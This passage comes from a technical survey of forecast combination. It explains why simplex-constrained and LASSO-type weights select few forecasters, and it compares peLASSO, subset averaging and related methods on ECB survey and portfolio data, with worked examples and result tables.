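Until then, economists who estimated optimal weights had mostly combined a handful of forecasts. Those with large panels used equal weights, or weights that ignored correlations. Conflitti and colleagues attribute this to the instability of weights estimated from little data and the computing needed for many forecasters. They argue that the constraint removes the instability and that an algorithm from portfolio research solves the computing problem. They described the accuracy of the resulting forecasts on new data as good in 2012 and as reasonable in the version published in 2015.

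### The constraint as an extreme LASSO penalty

Brodie and colleagues argue that the constraint has a stabilising effect. In their portfolios, a negative weight is a short position, which profits if the asset's price falls.

Suppose that the weights sum to one and that the negative ones add up to −n. The positive weights must then add up to 1 + n, so the sum of absolute weights is

∑ᵢ|wᵢ| = (1 + n) + n = 1 + 2n

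When the weights sum to one, the LASSO penalty λ∑ᵢ|wᵢ| equals λ + 2λn, where n is the total absolute value of the negative weights. The first term is constant, so only negative weights add to the penalty, by 2λ per unit.

When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, their absolute values also sum to one, so the LASSO penalty always equals λ and does not affect the choice of weights. Conflitti and colleagues can therefore describe their method as a LASSO regression with two extra constraints, although it has no tuning parameter.

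Raising λ can never increase the total of negative weights. Let w₁ be the best weights at λ₁ and w₂ the best at λ₂, with sums of squared errors S₁ and S₂ and negative totals n₁ and n₂. Each set is at least as good as the other at its own λ:

S₁ + 2λ₁n₁ ≤ S₂ + 2λ₁n₂
S₂ + 2λ₂n₂ ≤ S₁ + 2λ₂n₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(n₁ − n₂) ≤ 0, so a larger λ never comes with a larger n. Brodie and colleagues conclude that the solution without negative weights is optimal for every λ above some critical value.

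A small change to the simplex solution gives that critical value. Let V be the mean squared error of the simplex combination over the record, and let cᵢ be the average product of forecaster i's error and the combination's error. Moving a tiny weight ε from the combination to forecaster i changes the mean squared error by about 2ε(cᵢ − V). At the simplex solution, cᵢ equals V for every forecaster with a positive weight. For the rest, cᵢ is at least V, because otherwise giving them some weight would lower the mean squared error.

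If cᵢ is larger than V, a small negative weight on forecaster i improves the fit by 2(cᵢ − V) per unit. It also increases the penalty by 2τ per unit, where τ = λ/T converts the penalty to the scale of an average. A negative weight therefore helps only if cᵢ − V exceeds τ, and the critical τ is the largest cᵢ − V in the panel. A fairly accurate forecaster can still get a weight of zero if its errors move too closely with those of the forecasters already in the combination.

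### Two correlated forecasters

Take again two unbiased forecasters with error variances of 1 and 4, and let their errors have a covariance of 1.8, which is a correlation of 0.9. With weights of 1 + n and −n the error variance is

(1 + n)² + 4n² − 3.6n(1 + n) = 1 − 1.6n + 1.4n²

Adding the penalty τ(1 + 2n) and minimising gives n = (0.8 − τ)/1.4 when τ < 0.8, and n = 0 when τ ≥ 0.8. The formula for the critical value also gives 0.8, since the worse forecaster's covariance with the better one is 1.8 and the better one's variance is 1.

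The last two columns of the table show how the same weights perform if the correlation of 0.9 came from a short record and the true correlation is lower.

| τ | Weights | Error variance, true correlation 0.9 | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.571, −0.571 | 0.543 | 0.902 | 1.261 |
| 0.2 | 1.429, −0.429 | 0.571 | 0.816 | 1.061 |
| 0.4 | 1.286, −0.286 | 0.657 | 0.804 | 0.951 |
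| 0.6 | 1.143, −0.143 | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| 0.8 or more | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple average | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.150 | 2.050 | 1.950 |

If the estimated correlation is right, increasing τ always makes the combination worse, and the simplex solution's error variance is almost twice the minimum. If the true correlation is 0.8, the unpenalised weights still beat the simplex solution, but a moderate penalty beats both. If it is 0.7, the unpenalised weights do worse than the better forecaster alone.

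With 20 independent observations, a single pair of forecasters with a true correlation of 0.7 is unlikely to have a sample correlation of 0.9 or more. But 63 forecasters form 1,953 pairs, and if every pair had a true correlation of 0.7, a dozen or so would have sample correlations that high. Unconstrained least squares puts its largest positive and negative weights on those pairs, because they seem to offer the most cancellation.

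Zou and colleagues describe the same protection in terms of the covariance matrix Σ, using a result that Jagannathan and Ma proved for portfolios in 2003. The simplex weights are the ones the Bates–Granger formula would give after an adjustment to Σ. Let ρᵢ be the excess cᵢ − V for each excluded forecaster i, and zero for the others. The adjustment subtracts ρᵢ + ρⱼ from the covariance of forecasters i and j, and 2ρᵢ from the variance of forecaster i.

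In the example the worse forecaster's excess is 0.8, so the covariance falls from 1.8 to 1.0 and the worse forecaster's variance from 4 to 2.4. The implied correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.65. The formula then gives the worse forecaster a weight proportional to 1 − 1, which is zero. The constraint thus works like shrinking the covariances that look suspiciously high, by an amount that the data determine.

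### Limits on the damage from bad weights

Zou and colleagues compare the simplex with looser constraints on the weights. When some fixed set of weights would give the correct expected outcome, they find that the bias of least-squares weights is, approximately, highest on the simplex and lowest with no constraint. Each added constraint also worsens the fit to past data. But the variance of the combined forecast is bounded on the simplex, which is not the case when the weights only have to sum to one.

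Their limit on the variance that comes from uncertain weights, given the current forecasts, is the sum of the squared individual forecasts, which is very loose. If 63 forecasters all predict growth of 2 per cent, the limit is 252, although every combination on the simplex is then exactly 2 and has no variance. The combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, which gives a tighter limit. If the forecasts run from 1 to 3 per cent, the variance cannot exceed 1.

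Non-negative weights that sum to one also limit the error itself, because the standard deviation of the combined error is at most the weighted average of the forecasters' error standard deviations. The combination's error variance therefore can't exceed that of the worst forecaster in the panel, however badly the weights are estimated, provided that the estimated weights are independent of the next errors. Weights that only sum to one have no such limit, which is why their expected error grew so quickly in the table in section 2.

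Simplex weights can still do worse than equal weights, despite the ceiling. Take ten forecasters who share an error of variance 1 and each add an independent error of variance 0.5. Equal weights are optimal and give an error variance of 1.05. If chance differences in a short record lead to equal weights on only four forecasters and zero on the rest, the error variance is 1.125, about 7 per cent higher. If one forecaster gets all the weight, it is 1.5.

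### Why most weights are zero

The sparsity has a geometric explanation. Each forecaster's record can be treated as a point with T coordinates, one for each past period. In the three-forecaster example, A is the point (1, 1), B is (3, 1) and C is (2, 2). Combining these points with weights on the simplex gives every point of the triangle with corners A, B and C. With more forecasters, the combinations form the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the records. Least squares on the simplex finds the point of the hull nearest to the outcomes.

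In the original example the outcomes were (2, 1), which lies on the edge between A and B. The next table moves them around.

| Outcomes | Position | Nearest point of the triangle | Weights on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | outside, below edge AB | (2, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (3, 2) | outside, beyond edge BC | (2.5, 1.5) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | outside, beyond corner A | (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 |
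| (2, 1.5) | inside | (2, 1.5) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

When the outcomes lie outside the hull of the forecasts, the nearest point in the hull is on its boundary. On the boundary of a triangle, at most two corners have positive weight. In T dimensions, each flat side of the hull has T corners, barring coincidences such as two forecasters with the same record, so at most T forecasters get a positive weight, however large K is.

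The same geometry applies to synthetic control, a method economists use to estimate what would have happened to a place without some policy. The method builds a weighted average of other places, with weights on the simplex, that resembles the place before the policy began. *An alternative to synthetic control for models with many covariates under sparsity* (2020) gives the limit as one more than the number of characteristics to be matched, which also covers the case where the target lies inside the hull.

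Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, prove that when the target lies outside the convex hull, the solution is unique and lies on a side of the hull visible from the target. They applied the method to California's 1988 tobacco-control programme, using 38 other states to match California on seven characteristics. Only five states got a positive weight, led by Utah with 0.335 and Nevada with 0.236.

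Outcomes in a forecasting record nearly always lie outside the convex hull of the forecasts. A single quarter in which every forecaster was too high, or every one too low, is enough, because no weighted average of the forecasts can match that quarter's outcome. Such quarters occur regularly in recessions.

Large shared misses also push the solution toward very few forecasters. As the outcomes move further from the hull in a fixed direction, the nearest point in the hull ends up at the corner furthest in that direction, which is a single forecaster. Suppose growth was −5 per cent in one quarter of a 20-quarter record, when one forecaster had predicted 2 per cent and another 1 per cent. Their squared errors are 49 and 36. The second forecaster can then have a mean squared error 0.68 higher than the first in the other 19 quarters and still tie over the whole record. So the weight may go to whoever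 happened to be most pessimistic before the recession, which need not reflect skill.

### Several perfect fits

If the outcomes do lie inside the hull and K is larger than T + 1, the simplex constraint does not determine a unique set of weights. Suppose the outcomes are (2, 1.5) and a fourth forecaster, D, with the record (1, 3), joins A, B and C. The weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) still fit perfectly, but so do (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0.25) and every mixture of the two. If A, B, C and D now predict 2, 2, 3 and 1 for the next period, the combined forecast can be anything from 1.75 to 2.5. This range is much narrower than the unlimited one in section 1, but choosing a forecast within it still requires a rule.

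A LASSO penalty cannot be that rule, since it is constant on the simplex. A ridge penalty can. Shen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Same Root Different Leaves*, add a very small one to simplex regression because it makes the solution unique. When the weights sum to one,

∑ᵢ wᵢ² = 1/K + ∑ᵢ(wᵢ − 1/K)²

so ordinary ridge and egalitarian ridge are the same method on the simplex. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) uses this property to combine 90 methods of forecasting large financial losses. On data for the FTSE 100 share index, the ridge penalty made the weights vary much less from method to method.

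Among the perfect fits, Abadie and Shang instead choose the one whose members are individually closest to the target, measured by the weighted average of their squared distances. In forecasting terms, this favours forecasters who were individually accurate over those whose large errors happened to cancel.

| Rule | Weights on A, B, C, D | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ridge penalty | 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.125 |
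| Individually closest forecasters | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |

D missed the second outcome by 1.5, so the second rule leaves D out, while ridge spreads the weight over all four.

### Computing the weights

Many programs can solve the simplex problem, but iterative ones often stop with tiny weights that should be zero. Brodie and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier studies overlooked how sparse portfolios without short positions are. They adapted least angle regression (LARS), which Bradley Efron and co-authors published in 2004 for the ordinary LASSO. It produces exact zeros and gives the solution for every value of λ in one run. This is possible because the weights change linearly as λ falls, and their slopes change only where a forecaster enters or leaves. Between two such points, the computer solves only one small set of linear equations, with about as many unknowns as active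 forecasters.

The ordinary LASSO path starts from zero weights at a very large λ, which is impossible when the weights must sum to one. Minimising the sum of absolute values does not identify a starting point either, because that sum is 1 everywhere on the simplex. The adapted algorithm instead finds its starting point by building up the weights until they sum to one, using past outcomes to decide how much weight each forecaster receives.

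The three-forecaster example with outcomes of 3 and 2 shows the steps:

1. All weights are zero. Each forecaster's score is the sum of past forecasts times outcomes, which is 5 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C. B has the highest score and starts to receive weight.
2. The algorithm recalculates the scores with the part of the outcomes that the combination does not yet explain. When B's weight is w, the scores are 5 − 4w for A, 11 − 10w for B and 10 − 8w for C. B and C tie at w = 0.5, and C becomes active.
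3. The weights of B and C now have to change in a way that keeps their scores equal. Here this means that B's weight stays at 0.5 and C's rises.
4. When C's weight reaches 0.5, the weights sum to one. B and C both have a score of 2 and A has a score of 1, so A stays out.

The result is (0, 0.5, 0.5), the same as in the geometric table. The calculation ends here for the simplex weights. A forecaster leaves the active set if its weight falls to zero during the calculation, but that does not happen in this example.

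Reducing λ further introduces negative weights. In this second stage, the algorithm keeps the sum at one with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that it updates along with the weights. Below the critical λ, which is 1 in this example, A gets a weight of −(1 − λ)/2, B keeps 0.5 and C gets 1 − λ/2.

| λ | Weights on A, B, C | Error in each past period | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
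| 0.5 | −0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 3 |

Brodie and colleagues report that their portfolio problems took a fraction of a second on a desktop computer of 2008.

### Results for portfolios

Brodie and colleagues tested the method on two sets of US stock portfolios, one with 48 industries and one with 100 groups of companies sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. Every year from 1976, they estimated weights from the previous 60 months of returns and held the resulting portfolio for 12 months. K is therefore below T in the first set and above it in the second. The weights had to sum to one and give the same past average return as equal weights.

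The solution without negative weights was very sparse. It held 4 to 11 of the 48 industries (about six on average) and 3 to 13 of the 100 company groups (about seven on average). The table shows Sharpe ratios over the 30 years, calculated here as the average monthly return divided by its standard deviation.

| Weights | 48 industries | 100 company groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| No negative weights | 0.41 | 0.30 |
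| Negative allowed, strongest penalty | 0.40 (8–16 assets) | 0.33 (11–20 assets) |
| | 0.34 (17–24) | 0.39 (21–30) |
| | 0.28 (25–32) | 0.40 (31–40) |
| | 0.26 (33–40) | 0.39 (41–50) |
| Negative allowed, weakest penalty | 0.22 (41–48) | 0.34 (51–60) |

The results on the industry data support the view that the simplex is enough. Non-negative weights did best, and each relaxation of the penalty made the result worse. On the 100 company groups, the simplex barely beat equal weights, and every portfolio with some negative weights did better than the simplex. The company groups have more assets than observations, which is where one might expect the strictest constraint to help most.

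The difference may lie in how closely the assets resemble each other. Portfolios sorted on the same two characteristics share some of the same drivers of returns, and negative weights can cancel the shared part. Professional forecasters of one variable also share much of their error, so these portfolios may be the better analogy for a survey. However, an investor has many more months of usable data than a survey has rounds. A later section considers whether forecasters should get negative weights.

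### Results for the ECB survey

Conflitti and colleagues tested simplex weights on the 63-forecaster panel described in section 1. Each quarter they re-estimated the weights from the five-year window and used them to combine one-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. They used the data available when the ECB sent out the questionnaire, so later revisions could not influence the weights. The benchmark was the ECB's summary, the simple average of all forecasts submitted that round.

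| | Mean squared error, simplex weights | Mean squared error, ECB average | ECB average minus simplex (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.80 | 2.76 | −0.04 (0.03) |
| Inflation | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.07 (0.01) |

For inflation, the simplex weights reduced the mean squared error by about 8 per cent, or the RMSE by about 4 per cent. For GDP growth, they were slightly worse than the simple average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Conflitti and colleagues also combined the survey's probability forecasts, which need a different measure of accuracy and are covered in a separate section below.

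The inflation result rests on a small sample, although it looks very precise at seven standard errors. A five-year window leaves at most 28 of the 48 rounds for testing, which contain about seven separate years because the forecasts overlap. Conflitti and colleagues corrected the standard errors for the overlap, but such corrections are unreliable on short records. Part of the difference between the two combinations could also come from the forecasts they include. The ECB average includes everyone who responded in a round, while the simplex weights apply to the 63 regulars and include forecasts that the economists filled in for missing answers.

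The recession of 2008–09 dominates the GDP errors. Euro-area output was about 5 per cent lower in early 2009 than a year before, when forecasters had still been expecting growth. An error of six percentage points in a single quarter adds 36/28, or about 1.3, to a mean squared error over 28 quarters, which would be nearly half of the 2.80. No weights on the simplex could have avoided most of that error, since they cannot take the combination below the lowest individual forecast. The weights had more scope to reduce the inflation errors. Euro-area inflation was above what forecasters had predicted for much of the 2000s, and a combination that gives more weight to the highest forecasts corrects some of that shared bias. This may explain part of the gain, although Conflitti and colleagues do not test it.

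Between 1 and 6 of the 63 forecasters had a positive weight for GDP growth, and between 2 and 5 for inflation. These are far fewer than the 20 that are geometrically possible with a five-year window. When only one forecaster had a positive weight for GDP growth, the combined forecast was that person's forecast, chosen on 20 quarters of data.

Conflitti and colleagues call the gains over the ECB average "rather modest" and suggest, citing work by Graham Elliott, that the forecasts are too similar for any weighting to gain much. They say the sparsity can be an advantage, because it selects a few forecasters who complement each other, or a drawback, because the selection is unstable, like the LASSO's, and the user cannot increase the number selected. As a way around this, they mention allowing negative weights and controlling the number of forecasters with a LASSO penalty, which would mean choosing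 a λ after all.

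## Discarding most forecasters and averaging the rest

Least squares on the simplex drops most forecasters, but it still has to estimate unequal weights for the few it keeps, using a short record. Diebold and Shin's partially egalitarian LASSO (peLASSO), published in a journal in 2019, drops some forecasters and shrinks the weights of the rest toward equality. It combines the LASSO, which drops forecasters but shrinks the remaining weights toward zero, with the egalitarian LASSO, which shrinks weights toward equality but drops nobody.

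### Two penalties at once

The peLASSO weights minimise

∑ₜ(yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)² + λ₁∑ᵢ|wᵢ| + λ₂∑ᵢ|wᵢ − 1/p(w)|

where p(w) is the number of non-zero weights. The λ₁ term is the ordinary LASSO penalty. The λ₂ term pulls the weights toward 1/p(w), an equal share among the forecasters who are still in the combination, instead of toward 1/K.

This objective is hard to minimise because p(w) is a whole number, so the target jumps whenever a forecaster enters or leaves. Suppose three forecasters have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The target is then 1/2, and the λ₂ sum is 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Moving a tiny amount of weight to the third forecaster changes the target to 1/3 and the sum to about 0.67, although the fit barely changes. Standard LASSO algorithms need a convex objective without such jumps. Fixing the set of non-zero weights makes the problem convex, but the calculation must then be repeated for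 every possible set. With 23 forecasters there are 8,388,607 sets, and every quarter and every pair of λ₁ and λ₂ would need its own search. Diebold and Shin left the one-step version for future work.

Another problem is that the formula penalises dropping forecasters. A dropped forecaster's weight of zero is 1/p(w) away from the target, so averaging 3 of 23 forecasters makes the sum in the λ₂ term 20/3, while averaging all 23 makes it zero. As λ₂ grows, the solution therefore approaches the simple average of the whole panel. Summing the λ₂ term only over non-zero weights would fix this.

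OSCAR, a penalty that Howard Bondell and Brian Reich proposed in 2008, comes close to the same goal without jumps. It limits a mixture of ∑ᵢ|wᵢ| and the sum, over all pairs of forecasters, of the larger of the two absolute weights. Raising the smaller weight in a pair to match the larger adds nothing to that pair's term, so many weights end up equal. However, the data determine the shared value, so three surviving forecasters could each get a weight of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 that averaging would give.

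Diebold and Shin instead split the problem into two steps:

1. Run an ordinary LASSO on all K forecasters, note which k of them have non-zero weights, and discard the weights themselves.
2. Shrink the weights of those k forecasters toward 1/k with egalitarian ridge or egalitarian LASSO, or simply average their forecasts.

Standard software can do both steps, even when K exceeds T. Step 2 covers only the survivors, so it doesn't charge for dropping anyone.

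Using two separate steps can also make the combined forecast worse. The LASSO may keep a forecaster because a negative weight on it improves the fit, but step 2 then pulls that weight toward 1/k, which is positive. In section 3's two-forecaster example, the best weight on the worse forecaster was −0.57, and averaging the two gave more than twice the error variance of the better forecaster alone.

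### Results on the ECB survey with hindsight

The experiment used the ECB panel of 23 forecasters and the 20-quarter window from section 1 to forecast year-on-year growth in euro-area real GDP. The evaluation covered the 65 quarters from 2000Q4 to 2016Q4.

For every method, Diebold and Shin tried 200 values of λ between e⁻¹⁵ and e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) and reported the one with the lowest RMSE over the whole evaluation period. This choice is ex post, unlike an ex ante choice, which uses only what was known at the time. The figures below therefore show the best that each method could have done with one fixed λ (or one pair, if both steps have a penalty).

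| Method | RMSE | Forecasters kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 | 23 |
| Ridge | 1.51 | 23 |
| LASSO | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 | 23 |
| Egalitarian LASSO | 1.50 | 23 |
| peLASSO | 1.40 | 3.0 |
| Best single forecaster | 1.40 | 1 |
| Median single forecaster | 1.53 | 1 |
| Worst single forecaster | 1.74 | 1 |

With hindsight, the peLASSO beat the simple average, but ridge and the LASSO did not. The peLASSO did equally well whether step 2 was a plain average, egalitarian ridge or egalitarian LASSO, because the best penalty for the two egalitarian methods was so heavy that they also gave the remaining forecasters practically equal weights. The best way to use the forecasters' past performance, again with hindsight, was to discard about 20 of the 23 and average the rest.

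The peLASSO's RMSE was 7 per cent lower than the simple average's, although the paper's text gives the figure as almost ten per cent. A one-sided test of whether the peLASSO is more accurate gives p = 0.15, so the gain could be due to chance. The test also does not account for the ex post choice of λ.

The gain remained after two changes to the experiment. The first started the evaluation at the 21st quarter, so that every estimate had a full window. The simple average then had an RMSE of 1.64 and the peLASSO 1.50 or 1.51. The second used the adaptive LASSO in step 1, which penalises forecasters more heavily if a preliminary ridge regression gave them small weights. This version kept only 1.7 forecasters on average and had an RMSE of 1.33, lower than that of any single forecaster. Its p-value was 0.17.

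### Which forecasters survived

The LASSO often selected less accurate forecasters over more accurate ones. It selected the forecaster ranked sixth by RMSE over the whole period in 32 of the 65 quarters, more than any other. It selected the most accurate forecaster in 27 quarters and the second-worst in 25. It never selected the forecasters ranked 2nd, 4th, 7th, 14th and 19th.

The selected forecasters changed over time, but one selected in one quarter was usually selected again in the next. This persistence would appear even without any skill, because consecutive 20-quarter windows share 19 outcomes. Diebold and Shin suggest that forecasters have different skills, with some better in recessions and others in recoveries, which may also be true. The forecasters ranked 1st, 6th and 22nd had long runs in the set just after the recession of 2008–09, whose extreme outcomes stayed in the window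 for five years.

### Rules without a penalty

Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon described trimming in 2004 as more of a "pragmatic folk-view" than the product of a clear theory. Diebold and Shin regard the peLASSO result as a foundation for it. Since the ex post solution was to discard most forecasters and average the rest, they tried doing that directly, without a λ. They compared three ways of choosing N forecasters each quarter:

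- take the N forecasters with the lowest individual errors over the past 20 quarters
- take the N forecasters that the LASSO selects
- calculate the past error of every possible average of N forecasts and use the best one

The table gives the RMSE of each.

| N | Individually best | Chosen by the LASSO | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
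| 4 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Up to 6, chosen each quarter | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.44 |

In the last row, past performance determines N, so the result doesn't depend on knowing in advance that 3 or 4 works well. The best-average rule then has to compare 145,498 averages every quarter. Its RMSE is 1.44, a gain of 4 per cent, which is no better than ranking the forecasters individually. That is a little surprising, since only the best-average rule takes account of how errors offset one another.

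The length of the window mattered more than the selection rule. With subsets of up to six forecasters, the best-average rule gave these results:

| Past quarters used | RMSE | p-value against the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| Up to 40, chosen each quarter | 1.38 | 0.11 |

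Diebold and Shin describe the last rule as completely ex ante. On average it used a window of 2.0 quarters and 1.38 forecasters. An average of 1.38 means that the rule used a single forecaster in at least 62 per cent of quarters, so it mostly follows the forecaster with the best recent record.

The dates of the experiment cast some doubt on these figures. The forecasts for growth in 2000Q4 came from the 2000Q2 survey, when the latest published figure was for 1999Q4. But the estimation sample for 2000Q4 runs to 2000Q3, so each quarter's choice of forecasters seems to use three outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Year-on-year growth in one quarter also shares three of its four quarterly changes with growth in the next, so a forecaster who was close in 2000Q3 was likely to be close in 2000Q4 as well. This would favour two- and three-quarter windows most, because all of their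 outcomes were still unknown when the forecasts were made, compared with only three in a 20-quarter window.

### How the LASSO can pick the wrong forecasters

Averaging the forecasters selected by the LASSO gave worse results than averaging those selected by a simple ranking, and the three-forecaster example from section 1 shows how this can happen. Forecasters A, B and C had past forecasts of (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the outcomes were (2, 1).

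| Forecasters averaged | Sum of squared past errors | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.11 | 2.33 |
| Any one alone | 1 | 2 or 3 |

The average of A and B fits perfectly, and the best-average rule would select it. But for any λ below 4 the LASSO selects B and C, because C's forecasts are twice as high as A's, so C contributes the same amount to the combined forecast with half the weight.

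The LASSO tends to favour forecasters who predict high numbers. As λ falls from a very large value, the first forecaster to get a non-zero weight is the one with the largest sum of past forecasts times outcomes. That sum depends on the level of the forecasts as well as their accuracy. This may be why the single forecaster the LASSO picked in the ECB experiment had an RMSE of 1.56, while the forecaster with the best recent record had 1.46.

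Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, make a related objection, based on a condition that Peng Zhao and Bin Yu published in 2006. The LASSO more or less needs this condition to find the right set of predictors reliably. If the right weights are all positive, the condition requires that when the past forecasts of anyone outside the right set are regressed on the past forecasts of those inside it, the coefficients add up to a number between −1 and 1. In the example, C's forecasts equal 2 times A's plus 0 times B's, so the sum is 2 and the condition fails. Professional forecasts of one variable all have roughly the same level, so their coefficients will tend to add up to about 1, which is at the limit.

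### When averaging a subset is optimal

So far the case for averaging a subset of forecasters rests on one survey. Elliott and Liao (2025) offer a theoretical reason for averaging a subset in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, a revision of a 2011 manuscript by Graham Elliott that Diebold and Shin call the work most closely related to theirs.

They split each forecaster's error into a shock nobody could foresee and the forecaster's own noise. They assume that every forecaster's noise has the same variance, that no two forecasters' noise is negatively correlated, and that no optimal weight is negative. Then they ask which correlations put the simple average at the greatest disadvantage.

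In the worst case, n forecasters have uncorrelated noise, and every other forecaster's noise has a correlation of 1/n with each of theirs. The best weights are then 1/n for each of the n forecasters and zero for everyone else. These weights are optimal because they give every forecaster's noise the same covariance with the combination's noise. If each forecaster's noise has a variance of 1, that covariance is 1/n for the n forecasters and n × (1/n) × (1/n) = 1/n for the others.

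The simple average does worst when the outsiders' noise is almost identical, because it then counts nearly the same error many times. If a share c of a very large panel belongs to the group, and a single forecaster's noise has the same variance as the unforeseeable shock, the simple average's mean squared error exceeds the optimum by a proportion of up to about (1 − c)². This upper limit is 4 per cent if four-fifths of the panel belong to the group and about 60 per cent if a fifth do.

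Elliott and Liao base their assumptions on forecasts of real GDP in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. Among pairs of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, the noise had similar variances and was always positively correlated. They measured the noise using a simple autoregression, which predicts GDP from its own past, as a stand-in for the best possible forecast. If forecasters know things the autoregression leaves out, their shared knowledge will look like correlated noise, so the true correlations may be lower.

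They also simulated a method that picks the subset of forecasters whose average forecast had the lowest past error. The table shows mean squared errors for eight forecasters and 100 past observations.

| Design | Optimal weights, if known | Estimated weights summing to one | Simple average | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters belong | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |
| Five belong | 1.200 | 1.293 | 1.304 | 1.263 |
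| Seven belong | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |
| Random correlations | 1.385 | 1.490 | 1.407 | 1.448 |

Subset averaging wins clearly when most forecasters should be dropped. It loses to the simple average when only one should be dropped, or when the correlations are random but still satisfy the three assumptions.

These simulations differ greatly from a survey with more forecasters than observations. Eight forecasters form only 255 subsets, and 100 observations are plenty to compare them. With 23 forecasters and 20 quarters, many more subsets can look good by luck. If forecasters appear to differ only because of luck, dropping some of them makes the combined forecast worse, as section 3 showed for ten equally good forecasters. With the same error variances and a panel of 23, keeping only three raises the RMSE by 7 per cent, coincidentally the same size as the reduction that Diebold and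 Shin found.

### Larger searches and combined penalties

Trying every subset quickly becomes impossible as the panel grows. The 63 forecasters in the panel of Conflitti and colleagues form 67,945,521 subsets of exactly six. Matsypura, Thompson and Vasnev (2018), in *Optimal selection of expert forecasts with integer programming*, solve the selection problem without listing them all. Let zᵢ be 1 if forecaster i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The error variance of an average of n forecasters is then

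(1/n²) ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ zᵢzⱼΣᵢⱼ

with Σ estimated from past errors. This needs no inverse of Σ, so it works when K exceeds T. A typical integer-programming solver first allows fractional values of zᵢ, which gives a lower bound on the variance of a whole family of subsets. If the bound is worse than the best subset found so far, the solver can discard the entire family.

Matsypura and colleagues found that selecting only a few forecasters worked best for ECB survey forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment. Averages of these small subsets almost always beat the average of the whole panel. The unemployment result comes from the same survey as the GDP result, so it adds less evidence than a separate panel would.

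Liu, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle Using Double Shrinkages*, simultaneously pull the weights toward equality, using weighted least squares, and toward zero, using a penalty. The method forecast the S&P 500's return above the risk-free rate significantly better than equal weights did. The pull toward equality had more effect in recessions, while the pull toward zero dominated in expansions. If that pattern is general, keeping the strength of each pull fixed would be a poor compromise.

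Averkamp (2024), in *Forecast Combination with Constrained Weights*, a dissertation at the University of Wuppertal, puts most of the LASSO-based methods into one problem. The weights minimise the estimated error variance w′Σ̂w subject to

∑ᵢ wᵢ = 1 and ∑ᵢ|wᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ γ

where aᵢ is a target for forecaster i and γ is a budget for departures from the targets. If every target is zero, γ = 1 gives the simplex weights. If every target is 1/K, γ = 0 gives the simple average. In both cases a large enough γ gives the unrestricted optimal weights. A standard quadratic solver can handle the problem once it has an extra variable uᵢ for each forecaster, with wᵢ between aᵢ − uᵢ and aᵢ + uᵢ and the uᵢ adding up to at most γ.

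Averkamp also showed that one can write the one-step peLASSO as a quadratic program with some integer variables, but did not implement it. The dissertation leaves the two-step version out of its comparisons because a preliminary selection step could precede any other method too. That objection is a fair criticism of the ECB experiment, in which only the peLASSO benefited from selection.

Averkamp instead proposed setting the targets by past accuracy. One version gives the more accurate half of the forecasters equal targets that sum to one and the rest a target of zero. The simulations used 24 forecasters and estimation windows of 40 observations. This table shows mean squared errors for some of the 72 designs, with γ chosen ex post.

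| Error correlation | Forecasters' accuracy | Simple average | Target zero | Target 1/24 | Target: average of the better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Similar | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | Similar | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | Very different | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | Similar | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | Very different | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The best shrinkage target depends on how much the forecasters differ. Shrinking toward the better half of them helped when accuracy varied a lot, but did some harm when the forecasters were similar and their errors only weakly correlated.

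### Keeping the average and tilting it

Lee and Lee doubt that discarding forecasters is the right way to improve on the simple average. The egalitarian LASSO works well only if a few individual forecasts can explain the average's errors. If the forecasts have common influences besides the average, many of them will each explain a little of those errors.

They instead regress the average's errors on each forecaster's deviation from the average, fᵢₜ − f̄ₜ. The combined forecast is

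f̄ₜ + ∑ᵢ bᵢ(fᵢₜ − f̄ₜ)

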